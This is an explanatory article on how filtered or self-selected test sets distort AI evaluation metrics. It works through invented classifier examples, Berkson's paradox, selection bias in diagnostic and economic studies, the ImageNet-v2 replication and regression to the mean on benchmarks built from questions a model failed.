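# Selection effects in evaluating AI systems on filtered or self-selected test sets

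## What does it mean for a test set to be selected?

In AI evaluation, a selection effect is a difference between a system's score on a test set and the score it would get on a random sample of the cases of interest, caused by how cases entered the test set. Statisticians in medicine and economics have studied such effects since the 1940s. They matter for AI because many test sets are far from random samples. For example, developers collect questions that earlier models failed, and users report conversations that went wrong.

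OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a language model released that April, gives two figures for harassment. On one set of conversations, the model's output stayed within policy 82.2% of the time, so 17.8% was disallowed. For ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would count as potential violations. The first failure rate is about 300 times the second, but neither is miscalculated, because they come from different sets of conversations. OpenAI built the first set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warned that the error rates there do not represent average traffic. For the second figure, it took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 generate a new final reply for each, and labelled those replies automatically.

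The factor of 300 is rough, because the two figures count slightly different things and OpenAI calls the second procedure experimental, with sometimes significant biases. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, allows a cleaner comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 on the whole test and 31.5 on a subset called HealthBench Hard (58.4 and 33.8 before adjusting for answer length). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the subset as 1,000 examples that are especially difficult for frontier models. The 25-point difference comes almost entirely from the choice of conversations.

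There are good reasons to choose cases this way. At a rate of 0.056%, a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain about six violations, too few to show whether a new model is better than the last one. OpenAI also says its older standard tests had become nearly saturated, meaning that successive models scored close to the maximum. In September 2026, OpenAI was still comparing its newer GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from production and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Such a set can be useful for comparing models but still give a very poor estimate of how often either one fails in use.

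### Populations and filters

The target population is all the cases an evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. For a deployed system, these are usually the cases it will encounter in use. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) defines the target population as the patients on whom a clinical model will make its predictions. A random sample is drawn from the target population with known chances that do not depend on the cases' attributes. A filter is any rule or process that makes some cases more likely than others to enter the test set, and the cases that remain form the selected set.

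A filter can be unintentional, and it can exclude only some items of a given kind. For example, a logging system that stores every long conversation but only half of the short ones is a filter. Whether a test set is selected depends on the target population. A random draw from the messages that users reported last month is a random sample if the target is those reported messages, but a selected one if the target is all messages.

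### The basic measures

Suppose that a classifier reads 1,000 messages, drawn at random from an online platform, and flags the ones it classes as harassment. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassing | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The harassing messages are the positive cases, and the harmless ones are the negative cases. Every common measure is then the fraction of one group that falls in another.

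| Measure | Share of | Among | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts | all messages | 935/1,000 = 93.5% |
| Error rate | wrong verdicts | all messages | 65/1,000 = 6.5% |
| Recall | flagged messages | harassing messages | 80/100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | flagged messages | harmless messages | 45/900 = 5% |
| Precision | harassing messages | flagged messages | 80/125 = 64% |
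| Prevalence | harassing messages | all messages | 100/1,000 = 10% |

Recall and precision have the same numerator, 80, and differ only in the denominator. Calibration is how closely a system's confidence in its verdicts matches how often they are right, so measuring it also requires the confidence for each verdict. If this classifier gives 64% confidence with every flag and 98% with every message it lets pass, it is well calibrated, because 64% of its flags and 97.7% of its passes are right. For a system that answers open questions, there may be no positive and negative cases, and then only accuracy, error rate and calibration apply.

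Statisticians call "the share of A among B" a conditional frequency and write it P(A | B). A filter adds a second condition. On a selected set an evaluator can only observe the share of A among those B that got in, P(A | B, S), where S stands for having passed the filter. The two are linked by an identity:

$$P(A \mid B, S) = P(A \mid B) \times \frac{P(S \mid A, B)}{P(S \mid B)}$$

The fraction on the right compares how often the filter keeps cases that are both A and B with how often it keeps B cases in general. An engineer who wants a harder test might keep all 65 messages that the classifier got wrong, but only one in five of the 935 it got right, which is 187. The classifier is unchanged, but its error rate on the new set is 65/252, or 25.8%, up from 6.5%. Recall also falls. Of the 100 harassing messages, all 20 misses stay but only 16 of the 80 hits do, so recall drops from 80% to 16/36,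 or 44%. The identity gives the same figure, since 0.80 × 0.20/0.36 = 0.44. When a filter keeps both groups at the same rate, the fraction equals one and the measure does not change. Filtering can also make stated confidence differ from accuracy, as it does here, where only 16 of the 61 remaining flags are right.

### What a filter can depend on

How far a measure moves, and in which direction, depends on what the filter looks at. There are five main possibilities.

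- The input, meaning what a case looks like before any system has processed it: for a test of personal health assistants, *RubricsTree* (2026) uses only 362 user-facing queries out of HealthBench Hard's 1,000 conversations.
- The true label: OpenAI's image tests for GPT-5.5 consist of combinations of text and image that are disallowed, with no harmless ones among them.
- The system's output: Corbin and colleagues simulated a hospital model that advises doctors against laboratory tests whose results it can predict with confidence, and a doctor who follows the advice never gets the result that would show whether the model was right.
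- Whether an output was correct: the builders of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the linguistic knowledge behind early reading lessons, cut their English pool from 377 questions to 140, because every model they tried had answered 217 of them correctly.
- Someone's choice: OpenAI measures factual errors in GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing such errors.

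The boundaries are not always sharp. A filter on correctness, for example, depends on both the output and the label. Whether a user flags a conversation depends on whether the output is wrong or looks wrong, but also on whether the user notices the problem and bothers to report it, and no evaluator can write that rule down. A test set can also pass through more than one filter. The 362 health queries come from a set that its makers had already chosen for difficulty, so a score on them reflects both steps. It also matters which model's correctness the filter used. OpenAI built its hard harassment set from the failures of earlier models and then used it to test a new one, which may well fail on different examples.

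Corbin and colleagues use a coarser scheme with three classes, borrowed from the statistics of missing data. Selection is "completely at random" when it depends on nothing about the case, "at random" when it depends only on features the evaluator can observe, and "not at random" when it depends on the label. Filtering on the model's output is selection "at random", since the output is computed from observed features. Filtering on correctness is "not at random", and so is a person's choice if it responds to the label. The distinction matters in practice because it determines whether an evaluator can work out from the records how likely each case was to be included.

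A selected test set can be described as a table with missing data. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) takes such a table as the basis of all AI evaluation, with one row per system, one column per test item and a result in each cell. A filter empties some of the cells. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the paper's table of 72 models by 1,055 problems is only 88.8% full, because older models ran on earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems. The missing results therefore belong to older models, which tend to be less capable. Anyone who averages each row over its full cells is comparing models on different selected sets.

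### Where the idea comes from

In the classic case, Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, objected to the common practice of looking for links between diseases by counting how often they occurred together in hospital records. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher forms the groups before any effects occur, but records are grouped after all the effects are present. As a result, two diseases that are independent in the general population may become associated in a study of hospital patients (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014, *A structural approach to Berkson’s fallacy*). Berkson's own example was gallbladder disease and diabetes, according to the reference site Catalog of Bias.

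For some thirty years this remained an argument without data. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, then reported a test using household interviews with 2,784 people from random samples of the population. Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement were practically unrelated, with relative odds of 1.06 (1 means no association). Among the 257 people who had been in hospital in the previous six months, the relative odds were 4.06. They were higher because 5 of the 17 people with both conditions (29%) had been in hospital, compared with 7% to 10% of everyone else. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the relative odds fell from 1.89 in the full sample to 0.37 in the hospital group. The hospital figures rest on only five people with both conditions for the first pair and one for the second, so their exact size means little, but they illustrate that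 the distortion can run in either direction.

The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents Berkson's paradox as a warning about studying any cohort chosen by a selection rule, and a benchmark can easily be such a cohort. Suppose two models each fail 20% of questions, independently of each other, and a benchmark builder drops every question that both answer correctly. That leaves 36% of the original set: the 4% that both models fail and the 32% that exactly one fails. On that benchmark, whenever one model is right, the other is wrong. The filter alone makes the models look as if they have complementary strengths.

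Physicians encountered selection effects when measuring the error rates of diagnostic tests. In *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, Feinstein traces two of the basic measures, sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate), to Yerushalmy in 1947. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that clinical studies can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. A common study design samples the sick and the healthy separately. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, notes that this design can't show how common the disease is or how likely a person with a positive result is to have it. The design also tends to include people whose condition is more clear-cut than doctors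 see in practice. A safety test set of blatant attacks and plainly innocent requests has the same two weaknesses.

In economics the problem was people who select themselves. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, showed that the bias from a nonrandom sample has the same form as the bias from leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. In Heckman's 1977 working paper of the same title the standard illustration is wages, which an economist can observe only for women who have taken a job. Write the wage as Xβ + U, where X holds the recorded characteristics, β their effects, and U everything else that bears on pay. Among the women who work, the average wage for given characteristics is

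$$E(Y \mid X, S) = X\beta + E(U \mid X, S)$$

If the last term is zero, the missing wages only make the economist's estimates less precise. Otherwise, a regression on working women mixes the effects on wages with the effects on who works. For example, having children may seem to lower a woman's market wage when it only changes whether she takes a job.

Heckman added that analysts create the same bias when they keep only households with complete records or stable families, and that it operates "in precisely the same fashion" as self-selection. So a user who reports a bad answer and an engineer who drops easy questions create the same statistical problem. He also said that econometricians mostly knew about the bias but ignored it in their estimates and qualified the estimates in words. OpenAI's warning about its hard set is a similar qualification, but OpenAI also published an estimate for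 ordinary traffic.

### Two things that selection is not

Small-sample noise also makes a test score differ from the true rate, but it averages out to zero and shrinks as the sample grows. Its typical size is √(p(1−p)/n) for a true error rate p and n randomly drawn cases. For the classifier's 6.5% error rate and 252 random messages, that is about 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 5% or 8% would not be surprising. The 25.8% on the engineer's hard set is about twelve times that far from the true rate. If the engineer collected a hundred times as many messages by the same rule, the result would vary less but stay around 25.8%.

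A weak selection effect can be hard to distinguish from none. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, includes only questions that tricked models on a panel drawn from five developers, whose models also appear on the leaderboard. To see whether this put Google's models at a disadvantage, the researchers rescored them on only the questions that had tricked at least two of the other four panel members. The score rose by 0.022, which is less than the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04. The result is compatible with either no selection effect for Google's models or a small one.

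Contamination, or training on the test data, is a different problem from selection. It changes how the system behaves on the test cases, because a model that has seen the questions and answers during training does better on them than on new questions of the same kind. Selection changes which cases are in the test. A random sample can leak into training data and a filtered set can stay secret, and Truong and Koyejo accordingly list missing data and contamination as separate faults. Writing new questions removes contamination, but the new test is as selected as the old one if the writers again keep only the questions that current models fail.

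## Which error rates stay the same under which filter?

A filter leaves the share of A among B unchanged if it keeps cases in B at the same rate whether or not they are A. In statistical terms, selection must be independent of A given B. This holds regardless of how many cases the filter discards or what it does to cases outside B.

A short count proves the rule. Suppose B contains N cases, and a of them are A. The filter keeps a fraction k₁ of the B cases that are A and a fraction k₀ of the B cases that are not. In the selected set, the share of A among B is then

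$$\frac{k_1 a}{k_1 a + k_0 (N - a)}$$

If k₁ and k₀ are equal, they cancel and leave a/N, the original share. If they differ, the share changes, except in the trivial case where all of B is A or none of it is. So the rule holds in both directions. Odds (the number of A cases for each case that is not A) make it easier to use:

$$\text{odds in the selected set} = \text{original odds} \times \frac{k_1}{k_0}$$

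An evaluator therefore needs only the ratio of the two keeping rates to predict how far a measure will move, apart from sampling noise. Simulations by Corbin and colleagues provide a check, using a model with a precision of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. One filter kept positive cases half as often as negative ones, which should halve the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The simulation gave 61%. The reverse filter should double the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%, which matches the simulation.

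### What the selected data alone can show

The counting rule gives the condition under which an evaluator can read a measure directly from a selected set. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved that in other cases no calculation can recover the measure without further information. They describe a study with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and add a node S for whether a case enters the data. They call P(y | x) recoverable if any two populations that fit the diagram and produce the same selected data must also agree on P(y | x). Their first theorem is that P(y | x) is recoverable if and only if Y is independent of S given X, which is the same condition as in the counting rule.

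Their proof for the simplest failing case, where selection depends on the outcome Y, uses two different populations that look the same after selection. For example, half of the messages on one platform are harmful, and the filter keeps all of the harmful ones and a third of the harmless ones. On another platform, three quarters of the messages are harmful, and the filter selects messages regardless of harm. Both selected sets are 75% harmful, so an evaluator who sees only the selected set can't tell which platform it came from, however large the set is.

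The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows what selection depends on, but not the keeping rates. An evaluator who also knows the rates can recover the original odds by dividing the observed odds by k₁/k₀, but the rates are often unknown. Bareinboim and colleagues also point out that selection bias can rarely be detected from the data alone.

### One classifier under four filters

Suppose that a classifier reads 10,000 messages, a random sample from a platform, and 200 of them are harmful. It has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

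| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Precision is 180/670, or 26.9%, so almost three out of four flags are false alarms. Accuracy is 94.9%, which is lower than the 98% that a classifier would reach by never flagging anything.

**Filtering by label.** Because harmful messages are rare, an evaluator may prefer a balanced set. She keeps all 200 harmful messages and draws 200 of the 9,800 harmless ones at random. On average, 10 of those 200 are false alarms. Recall is still 180/200 and the false positive rate is still 5% (10/200), because a message's chance of being kept depends only on its label. But precision rises to 180/190, or 94.7%. The filter kept every flagged message that was harmful but only one in 49 of those that were harmless, so the odds that a flag is right rose by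 a factor of 49, from 18:49 to 18:1.

The general formula for precision follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{recall} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

For this classifier it gives the following values.

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 66.7% |
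| 50% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* objects that precision characterises the dataset as well as the classifier. Precision depends on prevalence even when recall is high. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value* (2023) plots precision against prevalence for a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 10%. Calculated from those rates, precision is 91% on a balanced set and 9% where one case in a hundred is positive.

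A platform that confused the two settings and applied the 94.7% from the balanced set to its own 670 flags would expect about 35 of them to be wrong, but its moderators would find 490 that were wrong.

Varoquaux recommends the positive likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, for carrying a result from one prevalence to another. Here it is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying the odds of harm before the verdict by 18 gives the odds of harm after a flag. The starting odds are 1:49 on the platform and 1:1 in the balanced set, which leads to the two precisions above. An evaluator can therefore measure the likelihood ratio on a balanced set and combine it with a separate estimate of prevalence.

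Accuracy also changes under a label filter, from 94.9% to 92.5%. It is the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless messages (90% and 95%), weighted by the number of each, and the balanced set gives harmful messages more weight. In simulations by Corbin and colleagues, accuracy stayed the same under label filters, but only because the two success rates happened to be equal. The area under the ROC curve also stayed the same, but for a general reason. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the number of cases in each class.

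**Filtering by output.** Now suppose the evaluator reviews only the 670 flagged messages. Precision is still 26.9%, because the filter kept every flagged message, harmful or not. But recall appears to be 100%, because the 20 missed messages are not in the set. The false positive rate also appears to be 100%, because every harmless message in the set was wrongly flagged.

A partial filter on the output distorts the same rates, but less. If the evaluator adds a random tenth of the unflagged messages, the set gains about 2 misses and 931 correctly passed messages. Precision is again unchanged, and so is the share of harmless messages among the unflagged ones, 99.8%. Measured recall is 180/182, or 98.9%, and the measured false positive rate is 34.5%. The evaluator can correct both rates by counting each unflagged message ten times, which she couldn't do with the flagged-only set.

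**Filtering by input.** A filter on what a message looks like can change everything or nothing. Keeping the messages with an even serial number should change nothing, because serial numbers have no bearing on harm or on the verdict. Keeping only the English messages is different if the classifier works better in English:

| | Harmful | Of which flagged | Harmless | Of which flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
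| English | 150 | 144 (96%) | 7,850 | 314 (4%) |
| Other languages | 50 | 36 (72%) | 1,950 | 176 (9%) |

On the English messages, recall is 96%, the false positive rate is 4% and precision is 31.4%. All three are better than on the platform as a whole.

Bareinboim and colleagues repeat the result that selection on X leaves P(y | x) intact. For an input filter, this means that the share of harmful messages stays the same among messages that are alike in every respect the filter looks at. Recall and precision can still change, because they pool messages that differ in those respects and so depend on the mix. Corbin and colleagues simulated a filter that favoured inputs close to the model's decision boundary, which are the hard ones. Recall, precision and accuracy all fell from 75% to 63%. When the filter favoured inputs far from the boundary, all three rose to 85%. The model's calibration did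 not change in either case.

A second theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues shows what else the evaluator needs. If Y is independent of selection once X and some further variables C are fixed, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c, S)\, P(c \mid x)$$

The first factor, precision within each language group, comes from the selected set, and the second, each group's share of the flags, comes from unfiltered data. Suppose the evaluator has labelled all of the messages in other languages but only a random tenth of the English ones. Precision on this set is about 20%, but precision within each group is still correct, at 31.4% for English and 17.0% for other languages. According to the platform's logs, 458 of the 670 flags (68%) were on English messages. Weighting the two precisions by each group's share of flags gives the overall precision on unfiltered data, 26.9%.

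Recall is harder to estimate by reweighting because it requires each language's share of all *harmful* messages. Ordinary logs don't contain that share, because nobody has labelled the full stream. If the test set contains only English messages, no weighting can show how the system performs on other languages.

**Filtering by correctness.** Here, the engineer's recipe for a harder test keeps all 510 errors and a random tenth of the 9,490 correct verdicts, leaving 18 hits, 20 misses, 490 false alarms and 931 correctly passed messages. Recall falls to 47.4%, precision to 3.5% and accuracy to 65.0%, while the false positive rate rises to 34.5%. All the usual measures change because each is the share of right or wrong verdicts in some group, and the filter selects verdicts by whether they are right. If the set contained no correct verdicts, recall, precision and accuracy would be zero for any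 classifier.

The filter doesn't change the proportion of errors that are misses. It keeps all errors, whatever their type, so misses make up 20 of the 510 errors, or 3.9%, both on the platform and in the hard set. A complete or random collection of failures can show which kinds of failure are most common, but not how often the system fails.

The table compares the measures under the four filters: the balanced set, flagged messages only, English messages only, and all errors plus a tenth of the correct verdicts.

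| Measure | Random sample | By label | By output | By input | By correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 96.0% | 47.4% |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 4.0% | 34.5% |
| Precision | 26.9% | 94.7% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 3.5% |
| Harmless among unflagged | 99.8% | 90.5% | no cases | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 92.5% | 26.9% | 96.0% | 65.0% |
| Prevalence | 2.0% | 50.0% | 26.9% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

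### When the chosen cases are the obvious ones

The "By label" column holds only if the evaluator sampled at random within each class. In practice people often build a balanced set from clear examples of harm and innocence, so the set is filtered by how easy each message is as well as by label. Suppose that 100 of the 200 harmful messages are blatant and the classifier catches 95 of them, while it catches 85 of the 100 subtle ones. Suppose also that half of the harmless messages are plainly innocent, with a false positive rate of 3%, and the other half (heated arguments, quotations, dark jokes) have a rate of 7%. Overall, recall is still 90% and the false positive rate 5%. On a test set of only the blatant and plainly innocent messages, recall would be 95% and the false positive rate 3%.

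Medical researchers have measured how much this matters for diagnostic tests. They use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds of a positive result among the healthy. For the classifier, the odds of a flag are 180:20 among harmful messages and 490:9,310 among harmless ones, so the odds ratio is 171. Bareinboim and colleagues note that an odds ratio, unlike P(y | x), is recoverable when selection depends only on the outcome. It is still 171 in the balanced set. So if studies that recruit the sick and the healthy separately report higher odds ratios, they must differ from other studies in something besides the number of people in each group, such as which sick and which healthy people they include.

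*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to bias in such studies, describes two reviews that made this comparison. Both divided the odds ratio in studies with a given design flaw by the odds ratio in studies without it, so a result above 1 means the flawed studies overstate accuracy. In the 1999 review, which covered 218 evaluations of medical tests, odds ratios were 3.0 times as high in studies that compared diseased people with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

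The 2006 review covered 487 studies and examined a narrower design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls. It estimated a ratio of 4.9, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37 because only five studies had used that design. Those five studies came from two groups. The overstatement was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The 3.0 figure is therefore more reliable, although it describes a broader class of studies.

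A threefold increase in the odds ratio can correspond to modest changes in the underlying rates. In the invented example, moving to blatant harm and plain innocence raises the odds ratio from 171 to 614, a factor of 3.6, while recall rises by five points and the false positive rate falls by two. The change in a rate can also be larger. If a test set of clear cases gives a recall of 90%, and the whole threefold overstatement comes from recall, the true odds of detecting a harmful case are 3:1 instead of 9:1, and the true recall is 75%.

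A change in the odds ratio doesn't show how much of the effect is on recall and how much is on false positives. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a flaw that pushes the two in opposite directions may leave the ratio close to 1 and so go unnoticed. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs and disease severity affect measured accuracy. The sources of bias it examined generally affected sensitivity (recall) more than specificity.

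Selection can also make a test look worse. In the 2006 review, studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had about half the odds ratio of studies that chose patients by symptoms (0.5, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.9). The reviewers tentatively suggested that doctors send the most obvious cases straight to treatment and don't order the test for people who are probably healthy, which leaves the uncertain cases. A moderation test built from escalated messages could similarly leave out the most obvious violations and the messages that are probably harmless.

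A change in prevalence alone would not change recall or the false positive rate. But when researchers pooled 6,909 studies of medical tests, excluding those with a case-control design, both rates varied with prevalence. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times those in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. These findings limit how far an evaluator can rely on the likelihood ratio.

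The differences can be large for a single test. Among studies of one kind of scan for blood clots in the lung, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% where a quarter of the patients had a clot to 98% where 82% did, and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. This is probably because a clinic with more disease also sees different patients, such as sicker ones, though the data aren't enough to confirm it. A forum with ten times as much harassment as another probably also has a different kind of harassment. The likelihood ratio of 18 applies to both forums only if their harmful messages are about equally hard to recognise, and so are their harmless ones.

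### How a filter can create a trade-off

The same rule explains Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated attributes become associated because a filter depends on both. Suppose a laboratory trains 400 variants of a model. A quarter are very helpful and a quarter are very safe, and the two qualities are independent.

| | Very safe | Not very safe | Share very safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very helpful | 25 | 75 | 25% |
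| Not very helpful | 75 | 225 | 25% |

The laboratory publishes results only for variants that stand out in at least one respect. This filter removes only the 225 variants in the bottom right cell.

| | Very safe | Not very safe | Share very safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very helpful | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Not very helpful | 75 | 0 | 100% |

The filter kept every very helpful variant, so the share of these that are very safe is still a quarter. Among the variants that are not very helpful, it discarded all those that were not very safe, so every published one is very safe. A reader who sees only the published variants could wrongly conclude that helpfulness comes at the expense of safety, and might look for a mechanism that forces developers to choose.

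Bareinboim and colleagues call S a collider in such cases, because arrows from both attributes point to it. They add that a randomized experiment does not remove selection bias. Even if the laboratory assigned training recipes to variants at random, the published results would still show the trade-off.

The association need not be negative. For a filter with different keeping rates in the four cells,

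$$\text{odds ratio in the selected set} = \text{original odds ratio} \times \frac{k_{\text{both}} \times k_{\text{neither}}}{k_{\text{first only}} \times k_{\text{second only}}}$$

The laboratory's filter sets the keeping rate for "neither" to zero, the most extreme negative case. In Sackett's household survey, the rate for "both" was unusually high for respiratory and bone disease, so the two appeared positively associated. If the two attributes affect the keeping rate separately, so that their effects multiply, the fraction equals one and the odds ratio does not change. For example, a laboratory that published all of its helpful variants and half of its unhelpful ones, and then dropped half of the unsafe ones at random, would distort the totals but not create a trade-off.

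A filter on a single result can have the same effect if that result has two causes. Suppose that an agent fails a task whenever the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken, that each problem affects 10% of tasks, and that they occur independently. A tool is then broken in every failure with clear instructions, but in only 10% of failures with ambiguous instructions. An engineer who studies only the failure log might infer that ambiguous instructions protect the agent from broken tools. The engineer could correct this mistake by including the successful runs, because tasks with clear instructions usually have working tools too.

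## What happens when test questions are kept because a model failed them?

A model that answers a question wrongly once may answer it correctly on the next attempt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single failure suggests that a question is hard for the model but doesn't show how hard. A collection of failed questions therefore contains some that the model can rarely solve and some that it usually solves but happened to miss. When the model tries them all again, it gets most of the second group right, so its score rises even though the model hasn't changed.

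Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme value on a noisy measurement tend to be less extreme when measured again. Noise that averages to zero over all cases can still bias the chosen ones, because the selection favours cases whose noise pushed them towards that extreme. Researchers have worked through one example in detail, from image recognition, where the noisy measurement was agreement between people rather than a model's success.

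### The lost accuracy in ImageNet-v2

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. Its makers gathered candidate pictures from image search engines, showed each one to several paid annotators with a proposed label, and kept the pictures whose labels a convincing majority accepted. Recht and colleagues later built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, following the same procedure as closely as they could, to see whether progress on the original test images carried over to new ones. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it.

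The drop was puzzling because Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally hard. They used about ten annotators per picture to estimate its selection frequency, the share of annotators who accept the label. They chose new pictures so that the distribution of selection frequencies in each category matched that of the original set. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range.

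Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching had made the new set harder. The original pictures had passed a quality check, whereas the new ones came from a raw pool with many poor candidates. When most pictures in a pool are poor, a high reading from ten annotators is more likely to be too high by chance. So if an old and a new picture both have a reading of 75%, the true frequency of the new one is probably lower.

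They compare this to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins have the same record as those in pile A, so no analysis of the old flips can tell them apart, though new flips would quickly show the difference.

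Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of the bias. Suppose the true selection frequencies in the raw pool follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, and those in the original set follow one with parameters α + 1 and β, which lies slightly higher. If n annotators rate each picture and the researchers match the readings perfectly, the true frequencies s in the new set follow a mixture:

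$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{original}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{raw pool}}(s)$$

With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, the new set behaves as if 71% of it came from the intended distribution and 29% from the raw pool. Its average true frequency is 57%, compared with 60% for the original set, even though the two sets' measured frequencies match exactly. With 40 annotators, the share from the raw pool falls to 9%, but no finite number of annotators brings it to zero.

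To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh judgements from 40 annotators per picture, for all of ImageNet-v2 and part of the original ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues had measured average frequencies of 71% for the original and 73% for ImageNet-v2. In the fresh judgements, the averages were 85.2% and 80.7%. Both rose, probably because the second study screened its annotators and made other changes to improve data quality, but ImageNet-v2 went from two points above the original to 4.5 points below it. The old data also supported the explanation. Matching on five annotators instead of ten, which makes the measurements noisier, increased the loss of accuracy from 12 to 14 points.

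They then estimated how classifiers would have scored if the new set had the same true frequencies as the original. Reweighting the pictures by the frequencies measured with 40 annotators cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those measurements are still noisy, so this estimate contains some of the same bias. A standard correction called the jackknife, which extrapolates from how the result changes without one of the annotators, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Modelling the true frequencies directly reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The last estimate implies that about 8 of the 11.7 points came from matching on a noisy score.

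The 3.6-point estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, and some of it may not be a real loss of accuracy on new pictures. For example, the model doesn't account for some annotators accepting almost any label while others reject many, and Engstrom and colleagues think that including this might explain more of the drop.

### A failed attempt as a noisy measurement

A benchmark builder who keeps the questions that a model failed is also selecting on a noisy measurement, often with only one reading per question. Let p be the model's solve probability for a question, meaning the chance that it answers correctly on a fresh attempt. A filter that requires one failure keeps the question with probability 1 − p. Assume that attempts at the same question are independent. Then the share of all questions that the model first fails and later solves is the average of p(1 − p),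 and the share that it first fails is the average of 1 − p. Dividing one by the other gives the model's accuracy when it tries the kept questions again:

$$\text{accuracy on a fresh attempt} = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}$$

Here E is the average over all questions before filtering. Suppose the solve probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of p is then 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3, so the numerator is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the denominator is 1/2, and the accuracy is 1/3. If the filter requires k failures in a row, replacing 1 − p with (1 − p)ᵏ in the same calculation gives an accuracy of 1/(k + 2).

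| Failures required | Questions kept | Accuracy on a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 33% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 10% | 9.1% |

When one failure is required to keep a question, this model's accuracy is 50% on the original questions, 0% on the recorded attempts at the kept questions, and 33% when it tries the kept questions again. If a developer collects the failures of one version and the next version solves a third of them, that result isn't evidence that the update fixed anything, because the old version would also have solved a third of them on a second try. Running the old version again on the same questions would show this.

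How far accuracy falls depends on how much the solve probabilities vary. If μ is their average, the formula can be rewritten as

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]} = \mu - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{1-\mu}$$

If every question has a solve probability of 1/2, the variance across questions is zero and the filter has no effect on later accuracy, because every failure was due to chance. If the model always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, its accuracy falls from 50% to 0% on every later attempt. Expected accuracy before filtering is 50% in both cases, so an evaluator needs repeated attempts at the same questions to predict the filter's effect.

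The settings of the filtering model also matter. The grammar benchmark *M-GATE* ran each of its five panel models once at temperature zero to check whether a sentence tricked the panel. At temperature zero, a model always picks its highest-scoring next word, which removes most of the randomness. A model that failed a sentence would almost always fail it again, so its probability of solving any given sentence is close to either 0 or 1. This makes the selection more repeatable, but it also means that regression to the mean would raise the panel models' scores very little if they were retested on the sentences that tricked them.

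### What happens to the other models

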